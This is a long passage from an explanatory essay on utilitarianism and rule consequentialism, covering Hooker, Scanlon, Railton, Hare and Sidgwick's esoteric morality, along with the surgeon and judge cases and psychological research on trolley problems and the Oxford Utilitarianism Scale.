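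The figures are invented, but human beings plausibly do learn simple rules better than endless ones. The reply therefore depends on facts about human beings. If children could learn Code B as easily as Code A, Code B would win by 5 units, and the best code would move towards the verdicts of act utilitarianism. Hooker says in a footnote that he means to exclude generations living after any development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to teach. This exclusion keeps the code familiar, but it is hard to see how concern for well-being could justify it. Some critics, including McNaughton and Rawling, object more generally that certain moral rules hold necessarily, whatever people happen to be like.

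### An argument without a consequentialist premise

Critics say that if rule consequentialism doesn't collapse into act consequentialism, it is incoherent. They argue that someone who chooses rules because they do the most good should break one when she knows that breaking it would do more.

Hooker answers that a rule consequentialist needs no overriding commitment to maximising the good. Her theory consists of the claims that we should select rules by their consequences and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. He describes Sue, who wants above all to act in ways she can defend impartially. She believes she can do this by following impartially justified rules, and that rule consequentialism is the best account of which rules those are. She can keep Ross's promise without acting against any of her aims.

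Hooker also rejects an argument that many earlier rule consequentialists relied on. They assumed that the goal of morality is to produce the best consequences, and inferred that we should adopt whichever theory would do the most good if people accepted it. Non-consequentialists deny that assumption, and the most useful theory to believe may not be the true one.

Hooker's own argument uses reflective equilibrium and has no consequentialist premise. He claims that rule consequentialism is better than its rivals at providing an impartial principle that fits our considered judgements about promises, theft and helping others. Ross's list of duties also fits them well, but has no underlying principle to unify the duties. On Hooker's view, someone who is sure that you should keep the promise no longer has to choose between that verdict and a simple explanation. When two theories fit our judgements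 about equally well, he prefers the one with fewer assumptions. For this reason he is also unimpressed by consequentialists who count each person's own wrongs as specially bad for that person.

*On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* supports Hooker on one point, arguing that the objection applies only to versions defended by a commitment to maximising the good. Law (1999) agrees that Hooker escapes the original dilemma, but thinks that without such a commitment the theory is hard to motivate or justify. Levy (2014), in *The Failure of Hooker's Argument for Rule Consequentialism*, also finds the defence unsuccessful. Law's worry seems deeper, because if producing the most good isn't what finally matters, we need to know why we should choose rules only by their consequences.

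### Is the theory utilitarian at its foundation?

In Kagan's scheme, a moral theory applies a foundational device to a focal point. Hooker's device is the promotion of the good, and his focal point is codes of rules. On his view, breaking a promise is wrong because the correct code forbids it, and that code is correct because of its expected value. He is therefore a consequentialist at the foundation. Whether he is also a utilitarian depends partly on the priority he gives to the worst off. Suppose one code would leave 10,000 people with 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 people with 10 each, while another would leave the smaller group with 8 each and the larger group with 9. The totals are 1,010,000 and 980,000, so a utilitarian prefers the first code. If the well-being of the smaller group counts double, the scores become 1,020,000 and 1,060,000, and the second code wins. Hooker regards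 the choice between these two ways of counting as unresolved.

It is harder to say what role Sue's concern for impartial defensibility plays in the theory. If it only motivates her, the theory still rests on consequences, and Law's question has no answer. If it also explains why the rules with the best results have authority over us, the theory rests on an idea of impartial justification, and well-being is the measure we use to apply that idea. Sue would then resemble Kymlicka's utilitarian, who adds up well-being because she thinks everyone matters equally. Hooker says that his argument for the theory isn't part of its foundation, which suggests the first reading, but his defence of Sue is more satisfying on the second.

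Susan Wolf and David Copp answer Law's question by saying what morality is. Wolf borrows Rawls's definition of a practice and suggests that the point of morality might be the greatest good, even if that is not the point of anyone's life. Copp thinks morality exists so that people can live together with little conflict, meet their needs and cooperate. In Copp's *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, rule consequentialism is a "second-order" theory that could help to decide between act consequentialism, deontology and virtue theory. If morality is a social practice with a purpose, it makes sense to judge its rules by how well they serve that purpose. Hooker accepts this view but thinks it also needs support from our considered judgements. The utilitarian test would then have a role like the one Rawls gave it, based on an account of morality's purpose.

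### How far Hooker is from Scanlon

If Sue's ultimate concern is to be able to justify what she does, she sounds like a contractualist. Suikkanen, in *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, argues that the two theories are closer than philosophers have recognised. Both make the wrongness of an act depend on principles, which they compare by what life would be like under them. Hooker compares whole codes, while Scanlon compares one principle at a time. Hooker also assumes that 90 per cent of people accept a code, while Scanlon apparently assumes that everyone does. Suikkanen thinks either philosopher could have made the other's choices without giving up his kind of theory.

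The remaining difference is that Hooker ranks codes by the value of their results, while Scanlon ranks principles by the strength of individuals' objections to them. Suikkanen suggests that each ranking can be translated into the other. A contractualist can say that whatever makes a code's results worse is a reason to reject it, and a rule consequentialist can say that whatever gives someone a reason to reject a code makes its results worse. Since Hooker and Scanlon both want to match the same considered judgements, they may be describing the same ranking in different terms. Suikkanen is inclined to accept both theories.

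The original versions of the theories don't always agree, however. Scanlon lets people object only on their own behalf. If we can save either one person from death or a large group from paralysis, the one person has the strongest objection to not being saved, even though most people think we should save the group. Hooker's theory can add up the harms to the group. Contractualists can revise their theory to allow this, but Hooker has said that the difference from his own would then be quite subtle, and Suikkanen agrees.

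Two theories with the same verdicts may explain them differently, as John Gay's and Bentham's did. Hooker holds that breaking Ross's promise is wrong because people would be worse off under a code that allowed it. Scanlon holds that it is wrong because someone, most obviously the person who was promised, could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. If people turned out to cope perfectly well with unreliable promises, Hooker would have to permit more breaches. Scanlon might have to as well, but he would first consider what a breach is like for the person who relied on the promise.

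## A test of rightness that need not guide decisions

Hooker concludes that it is right to keep Ross's promise by testing codes of rules instead of individual acts. Other utilitarians still test individual acts. They say that breaking the promise is right if it does one more unit of good than keeping it, but that a sensible person will normally keep her promises without checking whether breaking them would do more good. The utilitarian principle is then purely a criterion of rightness, and utilitarians can recommend whatever decision procedure turns out to do the most good.

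### Bales and the burning building

Eugene Bales gave this distinction its standard statement in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971), where he argued that critics who call utilitarianism unworkable confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions. In *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), a Polish version of the argument, he worked through three of their objections.

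One objection to using utilitarianism to make decisions is that calculating takes time. Someone who sees a man drowning and sits down to compare the results of helping and not helping has in effect decided not to help. Another is that calculating never ends. If you have to choose between A and B, working out which is better is a third thing you could do. You must first work out whether to do that, which is a fourth thing you could do, and so on. The last objection comes from the American philosopher Richard Brandt. In his example, a Frenchman is living in wartime England, where the government has asked people to save fuel by keeping their rooms no warmer than 50°F. He expects nearly everyone to comply, so a few warm rooms won't affect the war. He concludes that he should heat his to 70°F, even though England would lose the war if everybody reasoned this way.

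Bales replies that all these objections concern deciding by estimating and comparing the likely results of each option. Someone can hold that right acts are the ones with the best results without recommending that method. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what makes pious acts pious. Utilitarians answer the same sort of question about right acts, and their answer could be true even if nobody could reliably identify those acts beforehand. Bales compares this with physics. A man in a burning building who tried to calculate from Newton's laws whether a jump would kill him might die in the flames, but this would be no reason to doubt the laws.

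The criterion can still be useful in practice, because someone who knows it knows what to look for. For Bales, a rule of thumb is good if accepting it leads people to perform more right acts. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, adds that people need never start an endless calculation about whether to calculate. Often it is best not to ask, and people can develop a habit of thinking longer about decisions that are important or hard to predict.

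The distinction doesn't protect utilitarians from objections to the criterion itself. Suppose a few warm rooms would make no difference to the war. Then, by the criterion, the Frenchman seems to act rightly in heating his room while his neighbours stay cold, however he reached the decision. Bales isn't sure that the criterion has this implication, but he agrees that it would be a serious flaw if it did.

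### Railton's two husbands

Railton used the distinction to answer the complaint that consequentialists can't love anyone properly. He describes two devoted husbands. John says he is devoted to his wife, Anne, because people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might well find this hurtful. Juan says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help, Juan says that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who had the greatest need.

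According to Railton, John thinks the way subjective consequentialism recommends, which is that people should always try to work out which act would do the most good, and then do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent thinks. Juan seems to be what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist, who wants his life to meet the objective standard but isn't committed to any particular way of deciding. He acts from love, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible.

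Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A coach advises him to focus on playing for its own sake. He comes to love playing and wins more often, though he would have given up this approach if he had played worse. His wish to win doesn't conflict with his love of the game, and he needn't deceive himself about either.

Good motives and habits can lead people to do less than the best. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, imagines an art lover, Jack, who insists on seeing almost everything in Chartres cathedral, so he misses his dinner and has to drive in the dark. He would have done slightly better to leave earlier, but a person who could have torn himself away would have enjoyed the cathedral less. Similarly, someone who always helps at once in an emergency will occasionally make a mistake that he would have avoided by stopping to think.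 Railton thinks he should keep the habit if he can't acquire a better one. But Railton calls the mistaken act wrong, whereas a rule consequentialist could call it right if it conformed to the best rules. Railton and Hooker might raise their children in the same way but disagree about whether the children act rightly when they keep promises like the one in Ross's example.

Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that Juan is still too much like John. They argue that the trouble goes beyond a consequentialist's motives, because the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Linda may believe that Juan acts from love and still mind that he will stay with her only as long as it does enough good.

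Railton answers that nearly all commitments have conditions. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, though he can't put both first when their interests conflict. That is true, but Linda could reasonably accept some conditions and not others. She might not mind that Juan would leave her if she became cruel, but mind very much that he would leave to do slightly more good elsewhere. Railton can say that Juan will do more good if he doesn't reconsider his marriage for small gains. Even so, on the objective criterion Juan acts wrongly whenever he stays and leaving would have done more good, and Linda may think he does nothing wrong by staying.

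### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare divides moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, which they learned as children and feel guilty about breaking. At the critical level, they set these principles aside and reason from the meaning of "ought", which Hare thinks leads to utilitarianism. He imagines an archangel who knows everything relevant, thinks instantly and is never biased, and so needs only critical thinking. He also imagines someone at the other extreme, who can't think critically at all and has to get his principles from others. Real people resemble each of them at different times.

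We can use critical thinking in a calm moment to decide which principles to teach and to cultivate in ourselves, and we can use it when these principles conflict. Hare describes a father who has promised his children a picnic when an old friend from Australia turns up for a single afternoon and wants to see the Oxford colleges. The principles about promises and friendship give opposite answers, so he has to think about this particular case. If he postpones the picnic, Hare expects him to feel bad about the children and thinks he would be a worse person if he didn't.

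Hare chooses everyday principles for the good that comes of people accepting them, much as Hooker chooses his code. But for Hare they are guides for fallible people and don't make acts right. The right act is the one the archangel would choose.

This gives Hare a reply to critics who cite the surgeon who kills one patient to save five. He can say that these critics recoil because they were brought up well, and that we should want surgeons to recoil too, but that this doesn't show the act would be wrong in an imaginary case where killing did the most good. The reply also weakens Sidgwick's appeal to the agreement between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. If common-sense reactions are only useful habits, a utilitarian who dismisses them when they conflict with her theory can't count them as evidence for it when they agree.

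Bernard Williams doubted that one person could combine the two levels. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that someone with a truthful character sees truthfulness as valuable in itself, but when she thinks theoretically she has to see that character as a device for producing good results. It isn't clear how she can believe this and then return to her ordinary convictions. Hare can answer that people often manage something similar. A doctor may know that her affection for her children is a product of evolution and love them no less. But the doctor has learned only where her affection comes from, while the utilitarian believes that truthfulness has no value apart from its results, which contradicts her everyday conviction.

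### Acts that are right only in secret

If most people do better without using the utilitarian criterion, some may also do better without believing it. Sidgwick took this idea further than most utilitarians have wanted to. He distinguished two kinds of exception to ordinary moral rules. In one kind, a utilitarian may think it right to lie about how she voted in a secret ballot, because people have no business asking and the lie helps to keep the ballot secret. These reasons apply to everyone in her position, so she is proposing a more detailed rule, and she can hope that everyone will follow it.

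The other kind of exception does good only while it remains rare, just as one traveller can safely cross a bridge that an army might break. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, but common sense allows individuals to choose it because there is no danger that too many people will imitate them. Lying is different because Sidgwick expects the feeling against it to decay once people openly agree that anyone may lie whenever it is convenient. An occasional useful lie may therefore depend on other people continuing to think such lies wrong.

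Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. It might be best for A to do an act and for B, C and D to blame him for it. Sidgwick thought the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret", although he published it. He also thought it might be best if ordinary people kept away from utilitarianism, since their calculations could lead to bad results. But he believed that such exceptions were rare, that concealment would usually damage the agent's own truthfulness, and that the problem would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians.

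Sen and Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. They objected to an elite governing others by a theory it keeps from them. Suppose that officials adopt policy B for the sake of total well-being, but tell the third person that the first person has a right to his larger share. One of her best objections is that giving everyone equal consideration doesn't require adding up their well-being, but she can't raise it because the officials have hidden their reasoning.

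Williams had already raised a different problem in "A Critique of Utilitarianism". If a utilitarian decides that people shouldn't think in utilitarian terms, her theory may have to "usher itself from the scene". It would then require only that people think in whatever way is best, and Williams held that this position no longer deserves the name utilitarianism. He left open whether this would show that utilitarianism is unacceptable or merely that nobody ought to accept it. Railton thinks Williams exaggerated how much consequentialist thinking people would have to give up, and Juan's willingness to discuss his marriage with his friend supports Railton's view.

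### Does a true moral theory have to be public?

Rawls required that the principles of a just society be public, meaning that everyone knows and accepts them and knows that everyone else does. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, compares this with two weaker requirements. One rules out esoteric theories, which in some circumstances require some people not to believe them. The weakest rules out only self-effacing theories, which in some circumstances require that nobody believe them. In a joke about such theories, included in the online quotation collection *esoteric morality*, the philosopher William Lycan writes that he firmly believes in a form of act utilitarianism but that the principle of utility forbids him to say so.

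Derek Parfit replies to the critics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we have to distinguish the theory we ought morally to try to believe from the theory that is true or best justified. Railton illustrates the difference with an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory, but the punishments wouldn't make Kant right.

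Eggleston uses Parfit's distinction against an argument that Williams gave in 1972. Williams said that if utilitarianism is true, it is probably better that people not believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better that they not believe it. He concluded that it is better either way that they not believe it. But "better" means "more useful" in the first half of the argument and "more accurate" in the second, so the conclusion does not follow on either meaning.

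Eggleston's main argument is that the ban on self-effacing theories would rule out nearly every moral theory. Suppose that common-sense morality requires you to prevent a disaster when you can do so with little sacrifice, and that the only way to save a million people is to press a button that makes everyone stop believing in common-sense morality. Then common-sense morality requires you to press it. Kantians face the same difficulty if the only way to avoid telling a lie is to make all rational beings stop believing Kant. The ban would spare only theories that put their own survival ahead of everything else, including people's lives, and nobody finds such theories plausible.

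This shows that a theory can be both true and self-effacing, so utilitarianism could be true even if it is self-effacing in the actual world. A critic can grant the logical point but reply that common-sense morality would require people to hide it only in a far-fetched emergency, whereas Sidgwick was discussing hiding utilitarianism in Victorian England. Her objection may be that it is wrong to manage people by deceiving them about morality, which, as Eggleston says, is a moral claim.

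Railton thinks a publicity condition begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts acts of teaching and promoting a theory from the test of consequences. But a prohibition on lying likewise exempts lies from that test, and no one may dismiss the prohibition just because consequentialists disagree with it. The publicity condition needs support from elsewhere in morality, and Kantians can offer some. If everyone is entitled to decide for herself what is right, deceiving her about what makes acts right is an especially serious wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, instead defend Sidgwick and think the possibility of secret morality helps to explain why we should accept consequentialism even while we disapprove of some of its implications.

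### Lyons on a criterion nobody can find

In *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism*, David Lyons raises a problem about the criterion itself, so distinguishing the criterion from a decision procedure can't remove it. He separates the basic utilitarian idea, that more well-being is better and that moral worth depends on promoting it, from any particular principle about right acts. He then asks which principle best expresses this idea, and assumes it is the one that would produce the most well-being if people conformed to it.

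The usual criterion for acts is the obvious candidate, but people can satisfy it perfectly and still miss some of the available well-being. In Lyons's example, Alice and Barbara improvise songs together. Suppose the music is worth 10 units when Alice sings high and Barbara low, 6 when they do the reverse, and 2 when both sing high or both sing low. If Barbara sings high, Alice does best to sing low, and if Alice sings low, Barbara does best to sing high. Each then acts rightly by this criterion, but together they produce 6 units when they could have produced 10. Some goods may also be unavailable to anyone who always performs the best act. A firmly honest person will sometimes be honest when a lie would do more good, but the trust other people can place in her may do more good than those lies would have.

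So the best principle might have to take account of acts, rules and traits of character together. Lyons calls this difficulty the combination problem. We would have to know how much effort to put into doing good directly, how much into supporting useful rules and how much into improving people's characters, and the answers would vary with the person and the circumstances. He thinks the relevant facts are largely unknowable, so even if there is a single best utilitarian criterion, we have no idea what it is.

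Perhaps no single principle would produce the most well-being, because it would come from different people following different principles or from everyone changing principles over time. People also sometimes break principles they accept, and their accepting a principle might have better results than their obeying it perfectly. Lyons thinks the basic utilitarian idea doesn't settle which of these possibilities to consider when we compare principles. If he is right, utilitarianism has no definite implications for conduct.

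A utilitarian can reject Lyons's way of choosing a criterion. The usual criterion answers the question of which acts are right, and it may be correct even if conforming to some other principle would do more good, just as a true theory may be harmful to believe. She can also apply it to Alice and Barbara jointly, and say that they acted wrongly as a pair although neither did so alone. But this doesn't help her find out which acts meet the criterion. A person takes only one of the options open to them, so nobody observes what the others would have led to, and Lyons points out that our guesses are prone to bias and wishful thinking. Utilitarians who recommend their theory as a way of settling moral disputes by looking at the facts therefore promise too much.

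### What kind of bedrock is left

A principle can explain moral truths without guiding anyone's thinking. If facts about well-being make acts right or wrong, they do so even when no one believes it. So utilitarianism can still be the foundation of morality in the explanatory sense. But it can be comprehensive only in a weaker way than its supporters once hoped, because its criterion classifies every act as right or wrong, but people often can't find out which.

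It is less clear whether utilitarianism can stand without further support. Sidgwick's test of an apparent axiom relies on the agreement of other competent judges, and there would be fewer of them if utilitarians kept their theory from most people. A small group of believers with the same education might all agree and still be wrong.

If, as Scanlon thinks, wrong acts are those we can't justify to other people, there is a more basic reason to reject a hidden foundation. On this view, whatever ultimately makes acts wrong must be a reason people can offer one another, and officials can't offer a principle they have to conceal from the third person. A utilitarian can reply that justifying ourselves to others is a useful practice, worth as much as the good it does. Thought experiments about demons don't help either side convince the other, because the two sides disagree about what morality is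 fundamentally about.

Keeping the principle of utility secret would also defeat Bentham's purpose of showing that certain laws were bad. The principle might still be true, but nobody could appeal to it in an argument about the law.

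## The charge of attacking a straw man

Utilitarians who argue for their principle in public often complain that critics attack a theory nobody holds. Deontologists make the same complaint about utilitarians. To attack a straw man is to refute a distorted version of a view and claim to have refuted the view itself. An objection of that kind doesn't show whether utilitarianism could be the foundation of morality. But a defender can also make this charge to avoid discussing something her theory implies.

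Mill spends much of the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* on misreadings. Some people thought that "utility" meant the opposite of pleasure, and so that utilitarians rejected beauty and amusement. Others, often the same people, thought utilitarians cared only about the crudest pleasures. Some took the standard to be the agent's own happiness, when it is the happiness of everyone concerned. Mill also answers the charge that the theory is godless. He argues that if God wants above all that his creatures be happy, as John Gay had believed, then utilitarianism is more religious than any other doctrine.

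Mill can correct these mistakes just by stating the theory. The charges of crudeness and coldness are harder to dismiss, because they are partly true of some utilitarians.

### Crude pleasures and cold hearts

Critics compared the followers of Epicurus, the ancient Greek philosopher who thought pleasure was the only good, to swine. The Epicureans replied that their accusers were the ones insulting human nature, because they assumed that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. Mill agrees, and adds that some kinds of pleasure are better than others regardless of amount. He says the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who knows both prefers, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. If they wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, it is higher in quality. This is why he thinks it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

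The reply conflicts with sum-ranking, which needs a single scale for all pleasures. Suppose that no quantity of good dinners could make up for losing poetry. Either poetry is worth infinitely many units, so that one reader's pleasure in it outweighs everybody else's dinners, or the two pleasures don't belong on the same scale. Mill notes that earlier utilitarians had usually said only that mental pleasures are safer, cheaper and longer-lasting. Pleasures can still be summed on that view, but enough dinners would outweigh the poetry, so a critic who said this about the earlier utilitarians had not misread them.

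Richard Yetter Chappell's "Bleeding-Heart Consequentialism" (2023) describes a modern version of the caricature, in which utilitarians are moral robots who would force people into experience machines because happiness is at least something they can measure. An experience machine is an imaginary device that simulates any experiences its user would enjoy. Utilitarians who think well-being consists in getting what you want can say that the machine is bad for anyone who wants a real life. Those who think well-being consists only in pleasure have to say that a more pleasant life in the machine would be better, though they may have other reasons not to force anyone into it.

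Critics also told Mill that utilitarianism makes people cold by leading them to consider only the consequences of acts, not the qualities of the people who perform them. He answered that every moral standard judges acts separately from persons. Someone who saves a drowning man in the hope of a reward does the right thing, though we can still think less of him. A clergyman objected that a tyrant might rescue his enemy from the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant's intention makes this a different act, of which the rescue is only the first step. He held that a motive affects the morality of an act only when it changes the act itself.

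Mill concedes that some utilitarians have cultivated their moral feelings but not their sympathies, though he says that other moralists make the same mistake. This concession about actual people leaves open whether someone who fully accepted the theory *ought* to be cold. Chappell tried to answer that question with his account of the fitting utilitarian.

### Naive and prudent calculation

Another objection was that nobody has time before acting to work out the effects on general happiness. Mill replied that one might as well reject Christianity because nobody can read through the Bible before every decision. He argued that people have had all of history to learn what murder and theft do to happiness, so nobody has to work this out again when tempted to steal. He also argued that most good acts are meant to benefit particular people rather than the world, and that only the few who can affect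 society at large need to think habitually about public happiness.

The claim that utilitarians must calculate before every act confuses the criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A critic may still suspect that they will calculate whenever breaking a rule seems likely to do more good. In *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022), Chappell says that this describes only a naive utilitarian, who trusts her first rough estimate. A prudent utilitarian has the same goal but treats such an estimate as weak evidence. Chappell compares them to archers on a windy day, where the naive archer aims straight at the target and misses, while a skilled one allows for the wind and may seem to be aiming at something else.

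Chappell borrows a list of reasons for caution from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. People often lack the time and information to calculate well, their own interests and affections distort their judgement, and others may copy a justified exception in cases where it isn't justified. Chappell concludes that violating people's rights is "practically guaranteed to have negative expected value", and that a sensible utilitarian will no more consider it than a sensible driver considers swerving into oncoming traffic.

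The caricature of a utilitarian who approves any atrocity whose benefits outweigh its harms also misstates the criterion. Utilitarianism compares an act with its alternatives, so an act that does more good than harm is still wrong if something else would have done better.

A reader's comment on the online post *beneficentric virtue ethics* raises a fair worry about Chappell's defence. People are notoriously bad at working out how to achieve their goals, and a utilitarian who reasons badly may do appalling things. Blaming the person's reasoning doesn't help much if the theory predictably leads ordinary people to reason that way. Neither the comment nor Chappell's reasoning settles whether teaching utilitarianism has such bad effects. If it did, Sidgwick's reasons for secrecy would be stronger, but the criterion could still be true.

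Some evidence also suggests that the theory's reputation doesn't depend on how its supporters behave. *Less Utilitarian Than Thou*, an essay by a blogger who sometimes identifies as a utilitarian, points out that many non-utilitarians accept breaking ordinary moral rules for a greater good, such as by misleading the public to avoid panic or blocking traffic to publicise a cause. Yet the blogger gets called a utilitarian for supporting policies such as letting people sell their organs, which needn't force anyone to do anything. The essay suggests that people dislike mixing arithmetic with something sacred, and then look for a more respectable explanation of their discomfort. That may well be part of the reason, but the essay compares only a few political opinions, and it doesn't show that the criterion forbids what critics say it permits.

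### The surgeon and the judge

A surgeon can kill one patient and use his organs to save five others who will otherwise die. A judge can convict an innocent man to prevent a riot in which ten people would die. Critics say a utilitarian must approve of both. Utilitarians may reply that in any real case the act would have worse results than refusing. They may also reply that if it did have the best results, it would be right. Chappell (2012), in *Counterexamples to consequentialism*, gives both replies, which answer different objections.

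Suppose that ten surgeons each become convinced that they can kill a patient undetected. One succeeds, for a net gain of four lives. The other nine are caught, and each exposure leads to ten deaths among people who are now afraid of hospitals, for a net loss of six lives. Together the ten operations result in a net loss of 50 lives, an average of five per surgeon. The figures are invented, but they show how a surgeon can correctly count the lives at stake in his own operation and still be badly wrong about what to do. Similarly, the judge may find that the riot happens anyway and that he has taught the next mob that threats work.

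The surgeon could also draw lots among his five dying patients and use the loser's organs to save the other four. If the organs match, one person dies either way, but with the lottery nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. As Chappell says, a committed consequentialist is unlikely to find that the harmful act is the best available, and someone who prefers it to gentler ways of saving lives probably has a flawed character.

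All this is a good answer to anyone who thinks that utilitarians would make hospitals and courts dangerous, but not to someone who objects to the utilitarian *explanation* of why the killing is wrong. The utilitarian and the deontologist agree that the nine surgeons who are caught acted wrongly. For the utilitarian, the victim's death counts heavily against the operation but the five lives saved count for more, so the operation is wrong only once the later deaths of people who were afraid of hospitals are added. For the deontologist, what each surgeon did to his patient is enough to make the operation wrong.

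The difference is clearest in the case of the surgeon who succeeds. If he had no better option, his act produced the most well-being, so it was right by the usual criterion, though a utilitarian can condemn him as reckless. Some consequentialists judge an act by the results the agent could reasonably expect, and they can say that he too acted wrongly. But their reason is still the danger to other people, whereas most people think he wronged his patient just as the other nine did.

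The reply that the act would be right if it had the best results accepts the implication but denies that it refutes the theory. Some utilitarians complain that the cases are too artificial to show anything, but their criterion is supposed to apply to every act, and they use artificial cases themselves, including the demon who rewards vicious motives. A better response is that our reactions to such cases are unreliable. As noted earlier, Chappell attributes them to the surgeon's recklessness, and his later blog post *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014) adds that merely stipulating that the act is for the best doesn't remove our aversion to it.

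We can test this explanation on an act that is reckless but uses nobody, such as driving through a red light at night. If the driver knows for certain that the roads are empty, most people would probably see little wrong with it. So stipulations can weaken an aversion to recklessness, at least sometimes. If the objection to the surgeon survives similar stipulations, something other than recklessness must explain it. A utilitarian may reply, with Hare, that we were brought up to recoil from killing and are better for it, but she is then explaining away a reaction to something her theory really implies.

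Critics can also make the case against utilitarianism look stronger than it is by raising the stakes. If the riot would kill a million people, many deontologists would convict the innocent man too. The judge's case separates the theories better if the riot would kill only two, because a utilitarian would still say that convicting him is right if nothing else is at stake, while a threshold deontologist would say that it is not.

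### What trolley problems measure

Psychologists have also caricatured utilitarianism. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless you push a stranger into its path. Researchers have usually called pushing the "utilitarian" answer and refusing to push the "deontological" one. Kahane, Everett and colleagues asked in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015) whether people who would push care more than others about everyone's good.

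They recruited Americans online for four studies and gave each participant four or eight dilemmas of this kind. They then looked for correlations between willingness to sacrifice one person and other attitudes. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

| Participants | What the researchers compared with willingness to sacrifice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 194 | Psychopathic traits, such as unconcern for "losers" | 0.29 |
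| 194 | Leniency about misconduct in business | 0.25 |
| 283 | Giving away part of an imaginary $100 bonus | −0.12 |
| 190 | Belief in duties to poor countries and future generations | 0.01 |
| 232 | Putting the greater good before oneself, one's family or one's country | None found |

The links with antisocial attitudes are weak. A correlation of 0.29 means that psychopathic traits account for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and the study with 190 participants found no such link. More importantly, people who would sacrifice one person showed no greater concern for strangers, even when the researchers allowed for psychopathic traits, although poor measures can also produce a result like that. In the last study, people could donate part of a real bonus of up to a dollar. They gave 36 cents on average, and the amount was unrelated even to their views about putting the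 greater good first.

Kahane and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing between aiming to do the most good for everyone and rejecting rules that stand in the way of that aim. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating pork rejects one religious rule, but that doesn't make her an atheist. *Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that egoists dismiss conventional moral rules too.

The group then developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire presented in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues 2017). They began with 94 statements and asked eleven philosophers, among them Singer, Kagan, Broome and Norcross, how well each one distinguished utilitarians from other people. They then gave 960 people a revised list of 77 statements and used the answers to cut it to nine. Five concern impartial beneficence, for example that we should feel obliged to give one of our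 kidneys to someone who needs it. The other four concern instrumental harm, for example that we may torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

In another sample of 282 people, scores on the two parts had a correlation of only 0.14. People who scored high on beneficence tended to have more sympathy for others (0.33) and to give away more of the imaginary bonus (0.40). People who scored high on harm tended to have less sympathy (−0.16) and more psychopathic traits (0.30), and they gave no more than anyone else. Among 81 people with training in moral philosophy, however, the correlation was 0.75. This makes sense if philosophers tend to accept or reject the principle that connects the two parts. But the researchers had deliberately approached some institutes that lean towards utilitarianism and some that lean against it, which would also tend to raise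 the correlation.

People with higher scores for beneficence were somewhat more willing to accept the sacrifice in trolley problems (a correlation of about 0.2), which fits badly with the earlier studies. The researchers found this puzzling and wondered whether it was because they had now asked what a character called Adam should do, whereas before they had asked participants what they themselves should do.

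Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) defend trolley problems in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They use a technique called process dissociation, which adds cases in which the harm does too little good to be worthwhile. Suppose that Ann and Ben each accept 60 per cent of the sacrifices that would save more lives. Ann accepts only 10 per cent of the sacrifices that would do too little good, while Ben accepts 60 per cent of those as well. The usual scoring treats them alike. The technique instead calculates two numbers for each person:

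*U* = (share of harms rejected when they do too little good) − (share rejected when they save more lives)

*D* = (share of harms rejected when they save more lives) ÷ (1 − *U*)

*U* measures concern for outcomes and *D* measures aversion to causing harm. Ann's *U* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her *D* is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Ben's *U* is 0 and his *D* is 0.4. So Ann dislikes causing harm but will do it to save lives. Ben is less averse to causing harm, but its benefits don't affect his choices.

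Conway and colleagues conclude that sacrificial judgements reflect genuine moral concern in both ordinary people and philosophers. They also found that philosophers who call themselves consequentialists accept such sacrifices more often than deontologists do. But *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* warns that ordinary people who accept them aren't necessarily consequentialists, since they may have other reasons.

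The two groups of researchers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ann cares about the number of lives saved, and the usual scoring doesn't distinguish her from Ben. But thinking that five deaths are worse than one is very different from thinking that strangers matter as much as one's own children, and *U* measures only the first.

Later work mostly supports dividing the scale into two parts. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, found the same two parts among 378 German speakers and criticized earlier research for relying on a "caricaturized view" of utilitarianism. Some translations have produced a different structure, though, so the division may depend partly on wording or culture. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* reports that respondents to a French version agreed more with the statements about beneficence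 (4.10 out of 7 on average) than with those about harm (3.19).

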